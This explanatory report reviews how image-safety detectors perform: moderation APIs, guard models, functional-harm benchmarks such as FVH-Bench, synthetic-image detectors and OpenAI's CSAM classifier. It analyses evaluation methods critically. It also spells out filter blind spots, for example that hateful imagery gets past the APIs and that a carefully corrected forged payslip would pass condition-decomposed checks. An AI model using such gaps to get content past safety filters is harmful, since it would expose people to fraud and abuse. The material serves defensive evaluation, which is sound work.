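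A much simpler detector, a set of small classifiers trained on CLIP embeddings, scored 0.859 on the held-out images, slightly better than PerspectiveVision. But it scored 0.365 on SMID, the collection of photographs that Q16's developers used. A developer who looked only at the held-out result would have chosen the detector that performed worst on new images. PerspectiveVision also resisted attacks well, staying correct on 91% of attacked pictures from the outside collection of generated images, averaged over random noise and the three calculated attacks.

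### Three detectors and 400 human labels

Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, needed a detector to count the unsafe pictures among 82,880 they had generated with seven open models. To choose one, they had two people label a random sample of 400 as safe or unsafe, and compared each detector's answers with the agreed labels. The Stable Diffusion checker matched these labels on 59.0% of the images. The classifier from an earlier project, Unsafe Diffusion (called MultiHeaded in UnsafeBench), matched them on 73.5%, and OpenAI's moderation endpoint on 89.2%.

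The two people agreed well, scoring 0.786 on the scale where UnsafeBench's labellers scored 0.47. The ranking is believable because all three detectors were tested on the same images. The Stable Diffusion checker's low score is unsurprising because it checks for sexual images, and the prompts also asked for violent, disturbing, hateful and political ones.

The 89.2% is harder to interpret. Agreement combines misses and false alarms, and a detector that passed everything would agree on every safe image in the sample. Many of the safe images were probably easy to classify. In a separate test with 50 unsafe prompts, the two Stable Diffusion models produced garbled text or meaningless patterns 80% and 66% of the time, and OpenAI's endpoint labelled almost all of these images safe. Agreement might have been lower on a sample of properly formed images.

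The choice of detector can also change a study's conclusions. Leng and colleagues tested whether newer multimodal language models produce more unsafe images than diffusion models. On a set of long, detailed prompts, OpenAI's endpoint flagged a larger share of images from all five multimodal models than from either diffusion model. The Unsafe Diffusion classifier, however, flagged 31% of images from Janus, one of the multimodal models, compared with 34% and 38% for the two diffusion models. Most comparisons still showed higher rates for the multimodal models, but the gap was less consistent than with OpenAI's endpoint.

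### Two moderation APIs in 2026

The most detailed recent test is by Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*. They used a language model to rewrite captions of news photographs as requests for harmful pictures, then gave both versions to five open image generators with their external filters switched off. Three were standard releases (Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev). The other two, AbsoluteReality and Juggernaut-XL, were community versions advertised by their distributors as able to make explicit content.

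Eight people then rated a sample of 1,500 pictures for sexual content, violence or gore, self-harm, hate speech and harmful stereotypes. They rated each picture as safe, mild, moderate or extreme, and every picture received at least four ratings. Harmful prompts did not always produce harmful pictures. Raters found violence in 89.2% of the pictures from gore prompts, but sexual content in only 47.6% of those from sexual prompts and self-harm in 34.5% of those from self-harm prompts.

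The researchers compared these ratings with three detectors: OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Amazon Rekognition and the guard model ShieldGemma. An image counted as harmful if people rated it mild or worse, and as flagged if the detector's score was above 0.5. The number of harmful images in each category can be calculated from the rates they report.

| Category (harmful images) | OpenAI precision | OpenAI recall | Rekognition precision | Rekognition recall | ShieldGemma precision | ShieldGemma recall |
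|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence or gore (516) | 93.4% | 68.6% | 93.7% | 63.4% | 59.3% | 37.2% |
| Sexual (184) | 98.2% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 70.7% | 10.0% | 20.1% |
| Self-harm (94) | 93.3% | 14.9% | 17.5% | 64.9% | 9.4% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech (234) | 3.5% | 4.3% | 100% | 6.8% | 22.4% | 56.0% |
| Stereotypes (183) | 5.2% | 8.2% | 0% | 0% | 9.9% | 31.7% |

OpenAI's results for sexual images are the clearest case of high precision with low recall. Its classifier flagged 57 images, 56 of which were harmful, but missed 128 other harmful images. Rekognition caught 130 of the 184 harmful images but also flagged 71 that people had rated safe.

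A supplier has good reason to prefer missing some sexual images to wrongly flagging innocent ones. Among the 1,316 pictures without sexual content, OpenAI's endpoint wrongly flagged about 0.08% and Rekognition 5.4%. If 0.1% of images were sexual, precision would be about 29% for OpenAI and just over 1% for Rekognition. This calculation is rough, since OpenAI's rate is based on one mistake and pictures from ordinary prompts would probably cause fewer false alarms. But it shows why a service with mostly innocent users might accept low recall, and why the 98.2% in the table would not hold there.

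ShieldGemma was no better than chance at telling sexual pictures from others (AUC 0.50), which is strange for a guard model. Giakoumoglou and colleagues do not investigate the cause. It is at least as likely that they prompted the model or read its answers incorrectly as that it cannot recognise nudity at all.

### Misses that a lower threshold could fix

OpenAI's endpoint found only 14 of the 94 self-harm images, but its AUC for self-harm was 0.95. This means it scored most self-harm images higher than most other images, although nearly all of their scores were below 0.5. The same is true of sexual content, where the AUC was 0.92. An operator could catch many more of these images by lowering the threshold for each category, but would also get more false alarms. Giakoumoglou and colleagues conclude that the limitations persist at every threshold, but their figures support that only for hate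 and stereotypes.

The researchers also chose the threshold of 0.5. The endpoint returns a yes-or-no flag for each category along with the score, and OpenAI advises developers to start with the overall flag. Developers who follow that advice may get different recall than the researchers did. Those who set their own thresholds have to keep checking them, because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that policies based on the scores may need recalibrating.

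The study offers little evidence on this point for Rekognition. According to AWS's *ModerationLabel* reference page, the service returns only labels with at least 50% confidence unless the caller sets a lower threshold. The AUCs that Giakoumoglou and colleagues report for it almost exactly match those of a detector that returns no scores below 50%. They probably kept the default setting, and if so, their data can't show how much a lower threshold would recover.

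Rekognition's precision on self-harm is poor for a different reason. The researchers seem to have used one violence score for both self-harm and violence. The percentages imply that Rekognition flagged 349 images in each category, and the totals still match when the researchers count mild images as safe. Using one score would make sense because the label list that AWS (2023) published puts self-injury under violence. About 327 of the 349 images did show violence, so most of the supposed false alarms for self-harm were pictures that an operator would want to block anyway.

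This also softens the finding that detectors miss self-harm. People saw violence in 72% of the pictures generated from self-harm prompts, and a detector can block such a picture because it shows blood, without recognising that the injury is self-inflicted. Pictures without gore, such as visual metaphors for suicide, are the most likely to pass. A service still needs the self-harm label if it wants to offer help to a user who may be at risk, rather than just block the picture.

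### Why hate and stereotypes escape

On stereotypes, all three detectors had an AUC between 0.46 and 0.49, about what random guessing would give, so no choice of threshold would have made the APIs effective. On hate, OpenAI's endpoint had an AUC of 0.49 and Rekognition 0.53.

Part of the explanation is that the detectors lack the relevant image categories. OpenAI's guide marks hate and harassment as "Text only", and an image sent without text automatically scores zero for both. OpenAI said in *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, which announced the current September 2024 model, that it was working to support images in more categories. In late 2026, the model's image categories are still sexual content, violence and self-harm. The endpoint has no category for stereotypes in either images or text.

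Rekognition's hate category is narrow. AWS's *Content moderation* page lists "hate symbols", which the 2023 label list divided into Nazi Party, White Supremacy and Extremist. A detector for a short list of emblems will usually be right when it finds one, but it will miss hatred expressed in any other way. The study's result closely matches this: Rekognition flagged 16 images for hate, all of them correctly, and missed about 218. Microsoft's service returns a separate hate score for images, which *Hate in Plain Sight* (2025) used when testing detectors on generated optical illusions with hateful content. For OpenAI's endpoint, the paper had to use the overall flag.

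Giakoumoglou and colleagues also tried to work around the missing categories. They say that for hate and stereotypes they used the highest score that OpenAI's endpoint gave in any category. Their percentages imply that about 286 images passed 0.5 on that measure. But the violence score alone passed 0.5 on about 379 images, and the highest score must pass 0.5 on at least as many. The published OpenAI figures for hate and stereotypes therefore cannot come from the method as described. OpenAI's documentation is better evidence here than the 4.3% in the table. According to it, the endpoint's recall for hate, labelled as hate, is zero for images without text.

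Adding a category would not solve the whole problem. Blood and nudity are visible in the picture, but whether a picture is hateful often depends on what a symbol means to a particular group, what the text in the picture says, or whether the scene celebrates something or documents it. Raters disagreed, for example, about whether a generated picture of a rally with British flags was hateful. Misspelt or distorted words in generated pictures may also be clear to a person but not to a detector. GPT-4V wrongly flagged over two-fifths of the harmless images in the hate category, even though its prompts included a definition of hate.

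When researchers use these detectors to build or score other tests, those tests can have the same gap. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) draws 660 pictures from UnsafeBench to test image editors. To avoid borderline cases, it ranks the pictures in each category by their highest score on OpenAI's moderation endpoint, then keeps the highest-scoring unsafe ones and the lowest-scoring safe ones. Since the endpoint does not score images for hate, the hateful pictures selected are those that also look violent, sexual or related to self-harm. A hateful caricature without any of those features would probably be left out.

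OpenAI publishes little that would help outsiders judge how well its moderation endpoint works on images. Its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives accuracy figures for 13 categories, all measured on text.

### How far the results carry

Measured recall depends on how mild images are labelled. For sexual content, "mild" could mean a suggestive pose or revealing clothes without any nudity, which many services allow. OpenAI's endpoint flagged only one of about 60 such images. Counting mild images as safe raised its recall from 30.4% to 44.4% for sexual content and from 68.6% to 78.3% for violence, but it still missed more than half of the clearly sexual images.

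Agreement among the raters was high for sexual content, violence and self-harm, at 0.80 to 0.85, but only 0.61 for hate and 0.62 for stereotypes. All eight raters had a Greek cultural background, and all the prompts were in English. Raters from elsewhere might well have judged some of the stereotypes differently. Their judgments could change the figures for hate and stereotypes by several points, but would be very unlikely to raise a recall of 0% or 7% to a good level.

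The results also depend on the generator. People found sexual content in 66% of the FLUX.1-dev pictures from sexual prompts and in 54% of AbsoluteReality's. In the full collection, OpenAI's endpoint flagged 10.4% of the FLUX.1-dev pictures and 45.8% of AbsoluteReality's. FLUX.1-dev may have produced milder pictures, or the endpoint may be worse at recognising nudity in FLUX.1-dev's style. Giakoumoglou and colleagues treat the flagged share as a lower limit on the harmful share, which is reasonable for a detector with high precision. But the flagged share is a poor way to compare generators, since here it would rank the generator with the most sexual content by human judgement as the least harmful.

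Switching off the generators' filters was the right choice for testing detectors, because a detector's recall can only be measured on harmful pictures. However, the study therefore cannot show how many harmful pictures reach the users of a hosted service. The endpoint's low recall also does not show how well ChatGPT checks its own pictures, since ChatGPT uses a custom monitor instead. The results apply most directly to a developer who runs an open generator and relies on one of these APIs, with a threshold of 0.5, as the only check.

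Some developers in that position choose a nudity filter instead. Leng and colleagues applied one to the output of their seven generators and used OpenAI's endpoint to count the unsafe images that still got through. On one set of prompts covering several harms, the share of unsafe images from a model called Bagel fell from 47.3% to 26.7%. The true share after filtering was probably higher, since the endpoint would have missed hateful images that the nudity filter also passed.

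### Whether an image is synthetic

Some detectors try to tell whether a picture came from a generator or a camera by looking for traces of the generation process. They do not assess whether the picture is harmful. Even an accurate detector would flag a harmless generated landscape and pass a photograph of a murder, which may break every policy on violence. Such a detector is useless to a company that checks the output of its own generator, because every picture is synthetic. It is more useful to a social network or a newspaper that receives pictures from strangers and wants to know whether an event happened.

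Giakoumoglou and colleagues ran four of these detectors, all originally trained on pictures of everyday scenes, on their 1,500 pictures. For three of the detectors, they also tested versions trained further on social media images, some of them explicit. The table gives each detector's average score for "synthetic", which would ideally be 100% because every picture was generated.

| Detector | Safe pictures | Extreme pictures |
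|---|---|---|
| DeFake | 77.9% | 67.0% |
| SPAI | 87.6% | 79.9% |
| SPAI, further trained | 81.4% | 97.3% |
| RINE | 57.5% | 48.9% |
| RINE, further trained | 74.7% | 88.9% |
| NPR | 34.4% | 24.4% |
| NPR, further trained | 60.0% | 73.1% |

All four original detectors gave lower scores to extreme pictures than to safe ones, although their task has nothing to do with content. The researchers attribute this to distribution shift, because the original training sets contained no explicit pictures. That is plausible, but the five generators produced extreme pictures at different rates, so differences between generators may explain some of the drop.

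The improvement after further training is also less certain than it looks. The test contained no real photographs, so a detector that labelled every image synthetic would have scored 100%. If most of the explicit images in the new training data were generated, the detectors may partly have learned to treat explicitness as a sign that an image is fake. Such a detector could label a genuine photograph of an atrocity as synthetic. Testing the detectors on real violent and sexual photographs would show whether they make this error.

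New generators cause a similar problem even when the pictures are harmless. Leng and colleagues generated 14,000 pictures from ordinary captions. On one set of captions, an open detector called AIorNot-SigLIP2 recognised more than 81% of the diffusion models' pictures as fake, but only 48% of those from Janus. They then retrained DE-FAKE (called DeFake in the other study) on real photographs and pictures from all seven generators, and its accuracy rose above 90% for each. When they trained it on fakes from Janus alone, it became nearly perfect on Janus but did badly on the others. Longer, more detailed prompts also made the multimodal models' pictures harder to detect. With these prompts, the retrained detector's accuracy fell from 93% to 80% for a model called TokenFlow, but stayed near 100% for the faster of the two Stable Diffusion models.

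## Detecting images that are harmful for what they enable

A generated image can be harmful because of what it enables, not only what it depicts. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this risk functional visual harm in *FVH-Bench*. One of their examples is a laboratory certificate that declares drinking water safe even though its measurements exceed the limits printed on it. The certificate could lead people to drink contaminated water, but it contains nothing that a detector for nudity or violence would flag. Their benchmark measures how often image generators refuse to make such images and how often detectors recognise them.

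### Functions and domains

The benchmark classifies each request by function and by domain. The function is the way in which the image would help to cause harm.

| Function | What the image does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action enablement | Helps someone understand, plan or carry out a harmful act | A hospital-style chart that tells people with serious symptoms to stay at home |
| Evidence fabrication | Serves as a false record, credential or proof | The water certificate |
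| Interface simulation | Imitates a screen or conversation in order to deceive | A trading app that demands a fee before it releases a withdrawal |
| Authority mimicry | Makes an institution or expert appear to support a false or dangerous claim | A contamination notice from an invented health authority |
| Persuasive packaging | Promotes something harmful to an audience | An advertisement for a webinar that promises risk-free income |

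The domain is the subject area of the harm. Four domains cover direct harm: physical hazards and violence, chemical and biological risks, self-harm and substance misuse, and bad medical advice. Another four cover deception and abuse: financial fraud, forged identities and credentials, cyber and platform abuse, and disinformation. The last two are hate, extremism and harassment, and sexual content and exploitation. A functionally harmful image may also show something violent or sexual, but it doesn't have to.

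Zhu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to write the requests. Separate copies of the model chose a function and domain, designed a scenario, wrote the request and reviewed it. Five people then independently judged each remaining draft, and at least four had to agree that it had a clear harmful objective, the right labels and consistent wording. Of 750 drafts, 669 entered the benchmark. Medical advice is the largest domain, and the mix of requests does not represent what real users ask for.

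### How often the generators refused

The 11 generators refused an average of 2.45% of the requests. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38% (36 requests). Wan 2.7 Image refused the fewest, at 0.45% (three requests).

Three multimodal models then graded each image from 1 to 5 on how fully it showed the requested harm and how well it would serve the harmful purpose. The scores averaged 4.46 and 3.87 across the generators. Human ratings of 300 images agreed closely with the automated ones. Fabricated evidence scored lowest on usefulness, at 3.57. The graders judged only how a document would look to an ordinary viewer, so a high score does not mean the document would pass a bank's identity check.

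GPT Image 2's low refusal rate may be compatible with OpenAI's April test, in which the company's filters caught 96.1% of forbidden images. OpenAI counted images that broke its own policies, while Zhu and colleagues counted requests that their reviewers considered harmful. Their grading rules also allow for requests for fictional or training material, which a company might reasonably permit.

Generators that followed the requests more faithfully also produced more harmful images, with a rank correlation of 0.96. This is almost true by definition, because every request was for something harmful. After adjusting for differences between generators and between requests, Zhu and colleagues found that images with better text and data tended to show the requested harm more fully, with a correlation of 0.44. This fits the argument in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) that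 accurate lettering extends what a generator can fake from scenes to written records, such as notices, invoices and receipts.

### What the detectors caught

For the detector test, Zhu and colleagues drew 500 images at random from those that people had confirmed as harmful. They added 200 harmless images in the same kinds of format, including guides, documents, interfaces and notices. In all but one of the tests, the detector received only the image.

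| Detector | Recall (500 harmful images) | False positive rate (200 harmless images) |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14.6% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, with the prompt | 43.0% | 0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, general policy | 49.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, general policy | 62.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, condition-decomposed | 80.4% | 0% |
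| GPT-5.4, condition-decomposed | 90.8% | 0% |

The first six rows show guard models. Qwen3-VL 8B, a small open model, and GPT-5.4 are general multimodal judges. In the "general policy" rows, each judge made one decision per image using a written policy covering the ten domains. The last two rows show results for a method that Zhu and colleagues designed for this kind of harm.

ShieldGemma 2 flagged almost the same share of harmless images as harmful ones, so its flags did not help tell the two apart in this test. In *ShieldGemma 2*, the ShieldGemma Team at Google (2025) fine-tuned the model for a different task, detecting sexual content, violence and gore, and dangerous content such as bomb-making instructions. On Google's own test images for those harms, it reached F1 scores of 85% to 94%. It accepts other policies, but the team did not fine-tune it for them. It also expects one policy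 per request, while Zhu and colleagues gave it all ten categories at once.

The other low scores need similar caution, because a guard model trained to recognise gore has not malfunctioned when it passes a fake invoice. The ImageGuard result also depends on a fix by Zhu and colleagues, who restored a part of the trained model that the released settings had left out. ImageGuard's developers have not confirmed the fix.

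Fine-tuning a detector for moderation does not by itself stop it from recognising functional harm. Shieldstral, which answers yes or no to a policy supplied at run time, received the same policy as the two general judges. It caught 220 images and Qwen3-VL caught 249, a difference that could be due to chance.

Zhu and colleagues report only one operating point for each detector. Llama Guard 4, LlavaGuard and Shieldstral raised no false alarms, so a lower threshold might have caught more harmful images without causing too many false alarms, as it could for self-harm with OpenAI's moderation endpoint. Checking this would require AUC figures, which the paper doesn't give.

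### What the prompt adds

Llama Guard 4 caught 73 of the 500 images when given only the image, and 215 when also given the prompt. It raised no false alarms either way. This fits OpenAI's April test, in which the prompt check caught most of the forbidden images that the image check missed.

The size of the gain probably depends on how openly the requests stated their purpose. This benchmark includes only requests in which reviewers could identify a clear harmful objective. A fraudster who knows about the filter can ask for a payslip with certain names and figures without giving the reason.

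Zhu and colleagues also didn't test Llama Guard 4 on the prompt without the image. It might have caught nearly all of the 215 from the words alone, in which case checking the prompt first would achieve the same result without generating the image. They didn't give the prompt to any other detector, so it is unclear how much the prompt would help a stronger one such as GPT-5.4.

Only the company that runs the generator is sure to have the prompt. A bank that receives a generated payslip, or a social network where someone posts it, has to judge the image with whatever context it has.

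### Harmful text inside images

A caption can make a harmless picture harmful. A photograph of a kitchen tap captioned "Water warning lifted, safe to drink" could make people ill if the warning is still in force. A detector has to read the caption, connect it with the picture and recognise what might happen if someone believed it. Even then, it can't determine from the image whether the claim is true.

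The ShieldGemma Team explicitly places this problem outside its detector's scope. Its listed limitations include images that look harmless but are unsafe because of the text in them. It also excludes conversations that mix text and images, because the model classifies one image at a time. Much of the harm that images enable depends on text in the image, the surrounding conversation, or both.

Some text is offensive in any image. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) studied insults, racial slurs and sexually explicit words that image generators draw into pictures. They found that existing methods for preventing explicit images did not prevent explicit words, and made harmless lettering much worse. Their partial remedy was to fine-tune the part of the generator that interprets the prompt.

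An operator could also extract the words from each finished image and send them to a text detector. That should catch many slurs if the lettering is legible. It would work less well on forged records, because the words on a fake payslip are ordinary payroll entries and the layout makes them look like proof.

Zhu and colleagues have some evidence on how much the layout matters. They turned 100 requests into plain text and asked five people to rate how well the text and the corresponding image would serve the harmful purpose. The images scored higher for all five functions. The gaps were largest for fabricated evidence and simulated interfaces, as expected, since plain text can hardly pass for a certificate or a screenshot. The results suggest that a detector that reads only the words would miss much of the evidence of harm.

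### Condition-decomposed detection

Under the general policy, a judge makes one overall decision. Condition-decomposed detection breaks that decision into smaller questions. For each of the five functions, Zhu and colleagues wrote three necessary conditions and one exception. The image must contain the relevant kind of content, such as a record or an interface, something visible in it must be substantively harmful or misleading, and the presentation must make the harm usable, for example by making a false record look like proof. The exception covers context that neutralises the harm, such as a clear label marking a document as a specimen.

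The first call to the model includes the image, enlarged details from it, and the conditions and exceptions for all five functions. The model outputs a separate judgement on each condition and exception, 20 in all. A fixed rule then classifies the image as unsafe if at least one function meets all three conditions and its exception does not apply.

Suppose the image is a payslip from an invented bakery. It shows gross pay of £2,900, deductions of £610 and net pay of £3,290, with a payment date of 31 June. A correct assessment for evidence fabrication would be as follows.

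| Check | Finding |
|---|---|
| Is it a record or claim that could serve as evidence? | Yes, a payslip is evidence of income |
| Are there visible signs that it is fabricated or misleading? | Yes, the net pay exceeds the gross pay, and June has 30 days |
| Does it present the claim as usable proof? | Yes, it has an employer, an employee, a pay period and itemised figures |
| Does clear specimen, fictional or training context neutralise it? | No |

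All three conditions hold and the exception does not apply, so the payslip is unsafe under the rule. The payslip describes no procedure and promotes nothing, so it fails the first condition for action enablement and for persuasive packaging, but meeting the conditions for one function is enough. If "SAMPLE FOR PAYROLL TRAINING" ran across the page in large letters, the exception would probably apply. Small print at the bottom might not be enough, because the label's prominence also matters.

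If the first call classifies an image as unsafe, the process ends. If it classifies the image as safe, a second call reviews the image for evidence that the first missed. If this review suggests that the image is unsafe, another call checks that finding. An image still classified as safe goes through the same review procedure once more, and the result is then final. Each image therefore needs between one and five calls.

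The extra rounds can change a safe verdict to an unsafe one, but no later call re-examines an image that the first call marked as unsafe. The extra rounds can therefore raise recall, but they can also add false alarms and cannot remove any.

### The cost in model calls

Zhu and colleagues report an average of 1.57 calls per image, compared with one for the general policy. That average cannot include the 200 harmless images, because all of them were classified as safe, which takes at least three calls (the first assessment and two reviews). Including them would have raised the average to at least 1.70, even with GPT-5.4, which missed fewer harmful images than Qwen3-VL did. On a live service, where nearly every image is harmless, the method would need at least three calls for almost every image.

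The same figure suggests that the extra reviews did not produce all of the improvement, although Zhu and colleagues published no results for the first call alone. Each harmful image that the first call missed needed at least two more calls. If the average covers the 500 harmful images, there were about 285 extra calls, enough for about 142 such images. The first call must then have caught at least 71% of the harmful images, more than either judge caught with the general policy. The conditions may not fully explain this difference, because the first call also included enlarged details, which the description of the general-policy test does not mention. Close-up views can make a considerable difference, as the crops did for OpenAI's DALL·E 3 classifier.

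### How far to trust the high recall

The detector had an advantage because Zhu and colleagues designed it around the benchmark's categories. They used five functions to write the requests, then gave the detector conditions for the same five. The general policy covers the ten domains but not the functions. A fairer test would use harmful images that another team collected without this list, some of which might not fit any of the five functions.

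GPT-5.4 may also have had an advantage because it helped write the requests. Images made from its descriptions might show harm in ways it can easily recognise. But this can't fully explain the improvement, because Qwen3-VL did not write the requests and its recall rose by 30.6 percentage points, slightly more than GPT-5.4's 28.2.

Zhu and colleagues also do not report whether the people who confirmed the 500 images as harmful saw the original requests. If these reviewers did, they may have labelled some images harmful because of a purpose that is not visible in the image, which would understate the recall of every image-only detector. If they saw only the images, the sample would lean towards visible harm, which would favour detectors that look for visible evidence.

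The test's weakest result is that the detector raised no false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless images would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 200, so the true rate could be as high as about 1.5% at 95% confidence. On a service where 0.1% of images are harmful, a detector with 90.8% recall and a 1.5% false positive rate would have a precision of about 6%. A sample of 200 is too small to distinguish it from a detector with the same recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, which would have a precision of about 48%.

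The harmless images also look easy to classify. The published examples include paper-folding instructions, the water cycle, a comic about a lost umbrella, a library catalogue and the minutes of a meeting. GPT Image 2 generated all 200, so none is a real document. A harder test would include genuine payslips, medicine leaflets and contamination notices, as well as fake phishing emails from staff training.

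An earlier experiment shows how much borderline images can matter. *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method, CLUE, on sexual and violent images. CLUE also splits each rule into conditions. For a ban on apparently fatal injuries, the model checks separately whether a person or animal is visible, whether it has bloody injuries and whether these seem likely to cause death. The test set had about 700 images that broke a rule and about 700 that came close to doing so.

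CLUE raised the recall of Qwen2-VL-7B, a small model, to 88.9%, compared with 36.7% when the model received all the rules at once. Its false positive rate, calculated from the published recall and accuracy, rose from about 1% to about 16%. The much larger InternVL2-76B improved on both measures, as recall rose from 79.7% to 95.9% and the false positive rate fell from about 9% to 6%. These models are now old, and CLUE differs from the newer method in several ways, including its corrections for a model's bias towards certain answers. Still, the small model's higher recall came with many false alarms on borderline images, and nobody has tested condition-decomposed detection on such images.

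### Forgeries without visible mistakes

The method flags the bakery payslip because of two errors that a careful forger would correct. If the payslip showed net pay of £2,290 and a payment date of 30 June, it would be just as false and much more useful for fraud. But it would no longer meet the second condition, because under the rules, looking like a document is not enough to show fabrication. Two more reviews would find nothing, and the method would pass it. Relaxing the condition would make the detector flag honest payslips too.

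Both fabricated documents that Zhu and colleagues show contain contradictions like these. One is the water certificate, and the other is a laboratory report that flags abnormal results but recommends treatment at home. Zhu and colleagues do not publish recall for each function, so recall on forgeries without contradictions could be much lower than 90.8%.

*SynCred-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a different way to catch such forgeries, by checking whether an image is AI-generated. The answer could be enough for a bank to decide whether to accept a payslip. The researchers made 600 images with GPT Image 2, including notices, receipts, certificates, screenshots and exam papers, and collected 450 real images for comparison.

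| Detector | Generated images flagged | Real images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 5.0% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.5% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5% | 4.0% |
| Hive AI, a commercial detector | 75.2% | 0.9% |
| Majority vote of five people | 63.0% | 27.0% |

Qwen3-VL 8B and GPT-5.4, the two judges in the functional-harm test, did very badly here. Qwen3-VL flagged real images more often than generated ones, and GPT-5.4 caught none of the fakes that looked like photographs of a screen. When models wrongly accepted a fake, 66.1% of their explanations cited its structured layout or template. This suggests that the models treated a professional layout as a sign of authenticity, though their explanations may not reveal what caused the error. The human figures come from university students who judged a smaller sample of 100 generated and 100 real images.

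Claude Opus 4.6 and Hive AI can detect many of these fakes, at least when they come from one known generator. These results don't show how well either would detect fakes from other generators, or real documents that someone has partly altered. Whether an image is synthetic also doesn't determine whether the claims in it are true.

Someone who receives a document can check its origin without relying on its appearance. OpenAI attaches signed provenance data and an invisible watermark to images from GPT Image 2.5. According to Wu and colleagues, a screenshot or file conversion can remove the signed data, and even intact data does not prove that the event or transaction in the image took place. They recommend checking important claims against authenticated records. For example, an accounts department that receives a screenshot of a payment should look for the transaction in its own records before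 releasing the goods.

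## Detecting child sexual abuse material with a specialist classifier

In the test on functional harm, general judges outperformed most models fine-tuned for moderation, but companies still use specialist detectors for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries, and Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) stress in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that every viewing harms the child again. A company that runs an image generator can encounter CSAM when users upload it or try to generate it.

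### Why hash matching misses new images

The standard check on uploads is perceptual hash matching. An operator needs both a program that computes the hashes and a list of hashes from confirmed abuse images. OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind* warns that some suppliers provide only one. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009, is the dominant program. Lists come from organisations such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American nonprofit that runs the CyberTipline for reports of child exploitation.

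A list contains only images already confirmed as abuse material, so matching against it misses new photographs of abuse and newly generated images. Looser matching would mostly flag unrelated images with a similar layout.

Hash matching still has some use against generated material. NCMEC offers a hash list for AI-generated CSAM, so once someone has confirmed a generated image, other services can find copies of it. Matching can also catch known images that users upload to a chatbot. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that some users uploaded CSAM and asked for detailed descriptions of it. The forbidden output in that case would be text, so checking the uploaded image is essential.

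Removing child sexual abuse material from the training data does not rule out a model generating new material. Thorn's *safety by design one year of progress* warns that a model may combine what it learned from harmless pictures of children with what it learned from adult sexual content. Thorn is a child-safety nonprofit that sells detection software, so it has an interest in the question, but image generators do routinely combine things that appeared only separately in their training data.

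### Two ways to find unknown material

*Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two approaches to images that match no hash. Some developers train a classifier directly on confirmed CSAM, which they can do only through an organisation that holds the material lawfully. Others combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age, and flag an image when the two results together suggest abuse. This proxy method requires no illegal training data.

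Abuse images do not always contain both signals. According to François and colleagues, proxy systems can miss images in which the child's face is not visible or the nudity is not explicit. Even when both signals are present, either model may miss the one it is meant to detect. If each model recognised 90% of the relevant images and their errors were independent, a system that required both to flag an image would catch only 81%.

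Age estimation also causes false alarms, particularly with legal pornography that features young-looking adults. The nudity detector correctly detects nudity in these pictures, so the classification depends on the estimated age. OpenAI's 2025 classifier for uploaded photographs mislabelled many adults.

A classifier trained on confirmed material can learn a wider range of indicators, but it depends on material that few developers can access. Those who can must work with the cases that reached the authorities, which may not represent all abuse. A classifier that learned mainly from photographs may also do worse on generated images, as NudeNet did with ordinary nudity. Buyers often cannot weigh these strengths and weaknesses because, as François and colleagues point out, they typically cannot find out which approach a supplier uses.

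### OpenAI's classifier

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a CSAM image classifier with a model card, a document that describes how a model was built, how well it performs and where it is weak (OpenAI, 2026). ROOST, a nonprofit that develops open-source safety tools, calls this the first model card for a CSAM classifier (*More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency*, 2026). ROOST was a launch partner, so its claim is not independent.

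OpenAI trained the classifier directly on abuse material. A partnership with NCMEC let the company train and test it on access-controlled data from past cases. The classifier gives each image a risk score, which Business Standard says helps reviewers decide what to look at first. People still have to review what it flags. The card also covers internal signals for severe subcategories.

A separate signal indicates whether the image may be AI-generated, which OpenAI says no other widely available CSAM classifier offers. The signal should not decide whether an operator blocks an image, because OpenAI's rules forbid the material whether or not it is generated. It is more useful to investigators, who need to know whether there may be a child to find. If a real photograph is labelled as synthetic, investigators might take longer to reach it. A generated image may also have harmed a child, since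 it can show a real child's face.

Operators have to add the classifier to their systems deliberately. OpenAI can return ordinary moderation scores along with generated text, but the CSAM classifier requires a separate request for each image. The general moderation endpoint can't replace it, because that endpoint's category for sexual content involving minors covers only text.

The classifier is free, but OpenAI gives it only to vetted organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST's free review console, Coop, does both, which could help small companies qualify. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material*, which relays a report by The Hill, says that OpenAI will not provide the classifier to individual developers who lack training in this kind of review. Restricting access makes it harder for offenders to test images against the classifier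 until one passes, but it also prevents most outside researchers from measuring the classifier's errors.

### What fell by 48%

OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. By its estimate, switching to the new one would cut the total number of flags by 48%. Reviewers would still find roughly the same number of images showing abuse among them, so each flagged image would be about twice as likely to be abusive.

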